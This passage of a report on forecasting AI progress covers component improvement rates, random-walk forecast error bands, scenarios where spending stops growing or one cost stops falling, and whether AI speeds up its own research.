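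However, they measure performance at one time, not how fast it is changing. A model that fails every time may be improving quickly, just as scores on a 500-step test would stay near zero while the error rate per step fell. Showing that judgement improves more slowly would take repeated tests on a scale with no minimum score. Baig and colleagues have come closest so far, with a test of choosing between research proposals on which newer models did no better than older ones.

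Data from ordinary work also point to a slower pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from METR's trend and the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the trend. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models did real tasks from Epoch AI to the standard the organisation sets for its own employees.

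Part of that gap exists because METR times professionals who are new to each task, like freshly hired contractors, whereas a company's own engineers already know the code and work faster. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer one hour might take METR's professionals several. Messy instructions and stricter standards probably explain much of the rest, since METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

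Verifiable tasks usually improve faster, but there are exceptions. A program can check answers about a picture, but images still caused most of the errors in Kelly and colleagues' test. Science questions can also be graded automatically, yet at a fixed price the odds of a right answer grew far more slowly than in mathematics. It is easy to verify whether a robot has picked up a part, but the robot can't make millions of attempts overnight unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace physical ones. Conversely, models learned to write fluent prose mainly through pre-training, which uses no grader of prose. Easy checking helps, but a developer also needs plenty of suitable tasks and a way to make many attempts easily.

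Among open-weight models, the price of reaching a fixed score fell about equally fast in mathematics and science, by factors of 4.7 and 4.6. The larger drop in mathematics across all models may therefore have more to do with competition between companies than with how easy the answers are to check.

### AI's four parts against the checklist

The next table applies the checklist to AI's parts. Entries marked "measured" are based on published data, and those marked "inferred" are based on how people build and use AI systems.

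| Feature | Hardware | Algorithms | Data | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement | ×1.3 to ×1.5 in arithmetic per dollar (measured) | ×2 to ×6 in compute efficiency (measured, but uncertain) | Unknown, apart from one-time gains | Unknown |
| Coupling | Low in chip design, high in memory and packaging (inferred) | High for the architecture, low for surrounding tools (inferred) | Low for text, higher for graded tasks (inferred) | Unknown |
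| Unit size | One chip, costing tens of thousands of dollars (measured) | One copy of the code, almost free (inferred) | From a free document to a $300,000 environment (measured) | $100,000 to $1 million for 500 tasks (inferred) |
| Customization | Little for chips, a lot for sites (inferred) | Little, except code for particular chips (inferred) | Little for text, a lot for workplace tasks (inferred) | A lot, because each field needs its own grader (inferred) |
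| Cost and speed of a trial | One to two years for a major chip design (measured) | Minutes for a small model, millions of dollars for a leading one (measured) | Unknown | About six months for one benchmark (measured once) |
| Effect of scale | Smaller transistors help, but less each time (measured) | Some gains grow with compute (measured only in small models) | Larger networks need more text (measured) | Unknown |

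Most of the missing rates of improvement are for data and evaluation. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the slowest-improving component eventually determines how fast the whole technology improves, so the missing rates could be the ones that matter most. A company could estimate some of them from its own records, for instance by tracking the cost of a task that still improves its latest model, or the cost of finding one real error in that model's work.

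### An ordinary software technology or a new class

There is a good case that AI is an ordinary technology at the fast end of the range. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* estimates that 106 of its 174 computing and communications domains improve faster than integrated chips, compared with 201 of all 1,757 domains. AI has the features that should make software improve quickly, such as free copying and cheap small trials. Its hardware is improving at the same rate as computing has for six decades, and more than a third of the growth in effective compute comes from higher spending. The price of achieving low GPQA Diamond scores has fallen more slowly than the price of optical telecommunications did. On this view, AI looks exceptional mainly because people focus on its newest abilities while budgets are growing rapidly.

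One argument for putting AI capabilities in a new class is that a technology domain is defined by a single function, while a single language model can write code, answer science questions and prove theorems, and improves at each at a different rate. Another is that some progress lets models do things no earlier model could do at any price, which a price ratio can't measure because there is no earlier price to compare. Other general-purpose technologies raise the same difficulty, though. Computers took on new functions for decades, and researchers still measured them by computations per second.

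A more fundamental difference would be AI speeding up its own improvement. The generalized Moore's law assumes that performance grows at a constant rate, so that dQ/dt = kQ. If better AI also made research proportionally faster, the equation would become dQ/dt = kQ², with the solution

Q = Q₀ / (1 − kQ₀t)

This is hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at t = 1/(kQ₀). With kQ₀ at 0.5 a year, performance would double in the first year and reach infinity at the end of the second. Genewein and colleagues expect limits of some kind to slow growth long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when.

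There are some signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study, which claims that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has also shortened, from 196 days over the whole period to about 110 in the latest update. However, this could also be because training budgets grew, reasoning models arrived, and the latest update uses different tasks. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without the rate of improvement rising, although the number of researchers had to keep growing to sustain that rate.

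The ordinary view better fits the evidence on the price of a fixed capability, although AI's measured rates are higher than those of any physical technology in the collections. Neither the patent rates nor the performance records offer a good comparison for new capabilities. A slowdown in spending would be the most informative test of the two views. If budgets levelled off, time horizons should start doubling less often under the ordinary view, whereas strong feedback could keep them doubling every few months.

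## Turning an improvement rate into a forecast

A technology that triples its performance every year improves 243-fold in five years if the trend holds, but a planner also needs to know how far off that figure could be. Expert opinion can be a poor guide. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). Farmer and Lafond instead measured how wrong a simple forecast would have been for dozens of technologies in the past, and used those errors to calculate a range around new forecasts.

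### A random walk with drift

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat each year's distance from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond let surprises last. In their model, the logarithm of performance, y, changes each year by

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, σ, is the technology's volatility. After a bad year, the model starts again from the lower level and doesn't expect performance to return to the old line. A fitted line can behave oddly at this point. When Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity from one, their forecast began with a sharp drop in the first year, because recent prices had been above the line.

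The forecaster estimates the drift by subtracting the first logarithm in the record from the last and dividing by m, the number of yearly changes. The forecast logarithm τ years ahead is the latest logarithm plus τ times the drift.

Two things can make it wrong. New shocks add up over the τ years, which contributes a variance of σ²τ. The drift is also only an estimate, with a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The total is

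variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts of the forecast's variance are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. With six yearly changes in the record and a ten-year forecast, uncertainty about the drift accounts for more than 60% of the variance.

### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, mostly from the Performance Curve Database. Starting from a past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes in cost, forecast every later year for which they had data, and recorded the errors. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility so they could pool the results.

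The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. The model matched the errors when it carried 63% of each year's shock over into the next year's change. That figure may be partly compensating for other faults in the model, because the individual cost records suggested a carry-over of only about 25%.

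Volatility (σ) also rose with the rate of improvement. On average, it was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the logarithmic rate, so forecasts for fast technologies are much less certain than forecasts for slow ones. Forecasts improved with longer records, at least up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail.

The forecast for solar panels used 33 yearly changes in cost, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. It gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same method gives the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. If a rival started at a third of the price of solar panels and its price stayed fixed, solar would be expected to catch up after 11 years. After 20 years, the chance that solar was cheaper would be only about 78%.

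These error bands are probably too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole records, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster with only the early part of those records could not have known which technologies to drop.

### Choosing between Moore's and Wright's laws

Forecast accuracy depends more on the technology than on the law used. Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. They ranked Wright's law first, with Moore's law close behind. More complicated laws did no better. One that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

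In their test on 51 products, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Wright's law still forecast only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. By their formula, if production grows by about 10% a year, cumulative production is only about a fifth as volatile as production, so it adds little information.

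Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth in production is about to change. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their deployment has to slow down. Under Moore's law, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower deployment. The equivalent choice of law could matter far more for AI, where spending has grown 2.5-fold a year.

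### An illustrative AI forecast

Suppose the compute efficiency of an AI method has tripled every year on average, over a record of six yearly changes, with a volatility of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, although a drift of ×3 is within the range of published estimates. The calculation for five years ahead is:

1. The drift is ln(3), or 1.10 a year, so the central estimate is 3⁵ = 243.
2. The variance is 0.5² × (5 + 25/6) = 2.29.
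3. The standard deviation is the square root of 2.29, or 1.51.
4. Since exp(1.51) is about 4.5, the one-standard-deviation band runs from 243/4.5 to 243 × 4.5, or from about 53 to 1,100.

If the model is right, the outcome has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling in that band. The central estimate is a median, and the mean is higher, about 760, because a lucky run of shocks adds far more than an unlucky run takes away.

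The band assumes that the forecaster knows the volatility exactly and that shocks are independent. Six changes are too few to measure volatility well, so the correction uses Student's t distribution, which gives more weight to extreme outcomes than the normal distribution does. The table adds this correction and then Farmer and Lafond's carry-over of 63%. Their formula for the carry-over is approximate for such a short record.

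| Assumptions | 68% band | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| Known volatility, independent shocks | 53 to 1,100 | 20 to 2,900 |
| Volatility estimated from six changes | 45 to 1,300 | 12 to 5,100 |
| Estimated volatility, shocks that carry over | 28 to 2,100 | 5 to 12,000 |

The last row is the most realistic, and its 90% band spans a factor of about 2,500. Someone choosing the size of a data centre could use it for little more than planning for several outcomes.

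A volatility of 0.5 may also be too low. Farmer and Lafond's relation between volatility and improvement gives 0.85 for a drift of 1.10, and a second version fitted on logarithmic scales gives 0.54. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the data, since the fastest-improving technology in their study, DNA sequencing, had a drift of 0.84.

The drift depends only on the first and last points, so those deserve the most checking. If the last measurement were too high by a factor of 1.65 (one standard deviation of the yearly shocks), it would raise both the forecast's starting point and the drift, making the five-year forecast too high by a factor of 2.5.

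### If spending stops growing

The random walk has a constant drift, but AI's drift may depend on growing budgets. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors for effective compute of 2.5 from investment, 1.5 from hardware and 3 from algorithms. If spending levels off, the simplest forecast leaves out the investment factor and uses the other two.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress would also slow if compute growth slowed. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rates of both algorithmic efficiency and METR's time horizons.

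We can apply their rule to Genewein and colleagues' factors. Compute now grows 3.75-fold a year (1.5 from cheaper hardware × 2.5 from higher spending), a logarithmic rate of 1.32. If spending stayed level, only the hardware factor would remain, and the logarithmic rate would fall to 0.41, or 31% of its current value. The logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress would also fall to 31% of its current value, which means slowing from ×3 to ×1.4 a year.

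| Scenario | Effective compute, factor a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | ×11.25 | ×180,000 |
| Spending levels off, algorithms continue at ×3 | ×4.5 | ×1,800 |
| Spending levels off, algorithms slow to ×1.4 | ×2.1 | ×41 |

In the last scenario, compute efficiency in the illustrative forecast would rise only about 5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. A 5-fold rise is right at the bottom of the widest band in the earlier table. A forecaster with a specific reason to expect such a change should therefore present it as a separate scenario and not rely on the band to cover it.

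Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching an 80% success rate would take seven years longer than without the slowdown, because more of the required progress would happen after compute growth slows.

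They checked one part of the forecasting model by comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both (R² = 0.91), though they levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between compute and time horizons when algorithms stay the same. It doesn't test whether algorithmic progress slows when experiments slow, an assumption that accounts for much of the predicted delay.

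Later data also raise some doubt about the model. METR's doubling time has since shortened from 196 days to about 110, so the model implies that the logarithm of compute should have grown about 80% faster. If it did not, training on long tasks or AI speeding up research may have changed the relationship, although METR's newer tasks could explain part of the difference.

### If one part stops improving

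Wind power shows how a bottleneck can spoil a forecast based on a steady trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs and forecast each cost component separately. For solar, the cost of panels and the remaining investment costs, such as installation and permits, each fell by about 12% a year. For wind, turbines became about 4% cheaper a year, but the remaining investment costs did not fall.

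Extending those trends gives a cost floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour for wind electricity, and a cost of $43 in 2050. A single falling line fitted to the total cost would eventually go below that floor. But the floor is also an extrapolation. Non-turbine investment costs range from about $200 to $1,500 per kilowatt between countries, so expensive countries may still be able to cut costs by learning from cheaper ones.

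AI work could have a similar floor. Suppose a job costs $90 in computing and $10 in human checking, and only the computing gets cheaper, by a factor of 3 a year.

| Year | Computing | Checking | Total | Fall over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.00 | $10 | $100.00 | – |
| 1 | $30.00 | $10 | $40.00 | ×2.5 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $10 | $20.00 | ×2.0 |
| 3 | $3.33 | $10 | $13.33 | ×1.5 |
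| 5 | $0.37 | $10 | $10.37 | ×1.1 |

The total cost falls fivefold in the first two years. Extending that pace to year 5 gives about $1.80, but the actual cost would be almost six times as high. A forecaster who had separated the two costs in year 0 would have expected this, even though checking was then only a tenth of the total.

### When similar technologies help

Breaking a technology into parts is worthwhile when the parts have clearly different trends and good records. Without good records, the extra detail adds assumptions. Atouife and Jenkins's electrolysis forecasts varied widely with such assumptions, so they recommend running several versions. The failure of the combined law in Nagy and colleagues' test is another reason to be cautious about adding detail.

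Other technologies can help in a simpler way. When a record is short, a forecaster can move its drift part of the way towards the average rate of similar technologies, which statisticians call shrinkage. If those technologies' rates have a standard deviation of s, the weight on the technology's own record is

w = s² / (s² + σ²/m)

and the comparison group gets the rest. The group gets more weight when the record is short or noisy, and less when the group's own members differ widely.

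In the illustrative AI forecast, the variance of the estimated rate, σ²/m, is 0.042. Farmer and Lafond's data include four fast hardware technologies, with logarithmic rates of 0.50 for transistors, 0.45 for memory chips, 0.58 for hard disks and 0.36 for laser diodes. These rates have a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so the AI record gets a weight of 17% and the hardware mean gets 83%. The combined rate is 0.58, which lowers the five-year forecast from a 243-fold improvement to an 18-fold one.

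Adding DNA sequencing, at 0.84, raises the group's average and spread and nearly triples the forecast, to 52. There is no obvious rule for whether DNA sequencing belongs in the group. It has little in common with AI in function, but hard disks and lasers are not much more like an algorithm.

A badly chosen group can therefore distort a forecast more than a short record does. The rates for these four technologies measure cost per unit, whereas the AI rate measures compute efficiency. AI algorithms, unlike hardware, can also be copied for free and tested cheaply at small scale. Pulling the AI rate most of the way towards the other four would discard real evidence, while choosing only software that succeeded would bias the forecast in the other direction. A forecaster should pick the group by function, metric and design before looking at its rates, and then report the forecast with and without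 it.

Shrinkage is easier to defend for volatility than for drift, because six yearly changes provide little evidence of how large a bad year can be, and dozens of other technologies provide much more. Farmer and Lafond likewise estimated one carry-over figure for all their technologies because the individual records were too short.

To test fairly whether information on a technology's design and on similar technologies improves forecasts, researchers could hide the last ten years of many records, forecast those years with and without the information, and compare the errors. Until such a test shows that the information helps, every forecast should include the plain trend as a baseline.

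### When AI speeds up AI research

Feedback could make the drift rise over time, which neither law allows for. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

r × e × s > 1

where r is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows a 1% rise in research effort, e is the rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capabilities, and s is the rise in capabilities from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. The three multiply because they form a loop. Better algorithms give more capable AI, which does more research, which gives better algorithms.

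They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They set r at 1 and s at 6.5 based on past data, and treat one index point as one logarithmic unit of capability. Tripling algorithmic efficiency then raises the index by about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

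The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per index point. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points between early 2025 and the survey's comparison model. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, which gives the 9% figure. At that rate, 7 points would raise research effort about 1.9-fold, which is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research.

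A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. With these numbers, r × e × s is about 0.56, so under the same equations feedback would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as outside inputs alone would. That growth would slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.

The conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, and assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for all stages of training, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may have grown faster than assumed, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

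Even a loop above the threshold may stay there only briefly. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would double, but further gains would require improving the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with new architectures. Capabilities useful for AI research could therefore accelerate while those needed in the rest of the economy did not.

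Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the lab's stronger position, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (2026).

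The two statements can both be true. Recursive self-improvement can mean any use of AI to build later AI, and that use could offset the growing difficulty of research without changing the overall rate of improvement. For a forecast, the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend. The November statement is a reason to recheck that trend soon.

Evidence from software development suggests that research has bottlenecks of its own. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), by He and colleagues, examines a firm with 802 developers that had ordered a doubling of output. Proposed code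 changes per developer did double, with no rise in the share later reversed. The extra code can therefore be sound and still be held up by review, design decisions or a lack of customers.

Scientists report a similar queue. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. AI is producing ideas and code faster than people can test and use them, which keeps e low. AI laboratories may have a shorter queue than biologists because they can test many ideas by running a program, but large experiments still wait for compute.

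### Noticing that a forecast is failing

One bad year is rarely enough to reject a forecast. In the illustrative example, the one-standard-deviation band after one year runs from ×1.7 to ×5.1, so growth of only ×1.5 would be disappointing but not surprising. After three such years, the forecaster should doubt the drift. Performance would have multiplied by 3.4 instead of 27, which is about two standard deviations below the forecast if shocks are independent, and 1.6 if they carry over from year to year.

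The forecaster should check the metric before changing the forecast. Fogelson and colleagues explain that when a score has a maximum, gains shrink near the top even when the underlying improvement is steady.

If the metric is sound, the next step is to look for a cause. Slower spending growth, a rising cost share for one component, or a growing backlog of untested changes can each appear before the overall rate of improvement drops. These are worth tracking from the start, as is recording what level of each would trigger a revision to the forecast.

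When no cause is apparent, the forecaster should add the new year to the record and recalculate. After one year at ×1.5, the average of the seven changes is ×2.7 a year. Starting from the new, lower level, the forecast for the original target date falls from 243 to about 82. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records forecast better, which is a reason to keep the older years rather than fit a new trend to the latest two or three.

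When a known event breaks the trend, averaging in new data one year at a time corrects the forecast too slowly. If a company freezes its budget, for example, the forecast would stay too high for most of a decade. It is better to switch to the scenario for level spending and widen the forecast's range, since there is little data on how AI improves without growing budgets.

If progress stays above the band for several years, the cause could be feedback, a surge in spending or a single new method. Feedback is the more likely explanation if progress speeds up while compute and staff grow no faster than before. Outsiders can't check this without figures that AI companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical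 advances comes from AI.
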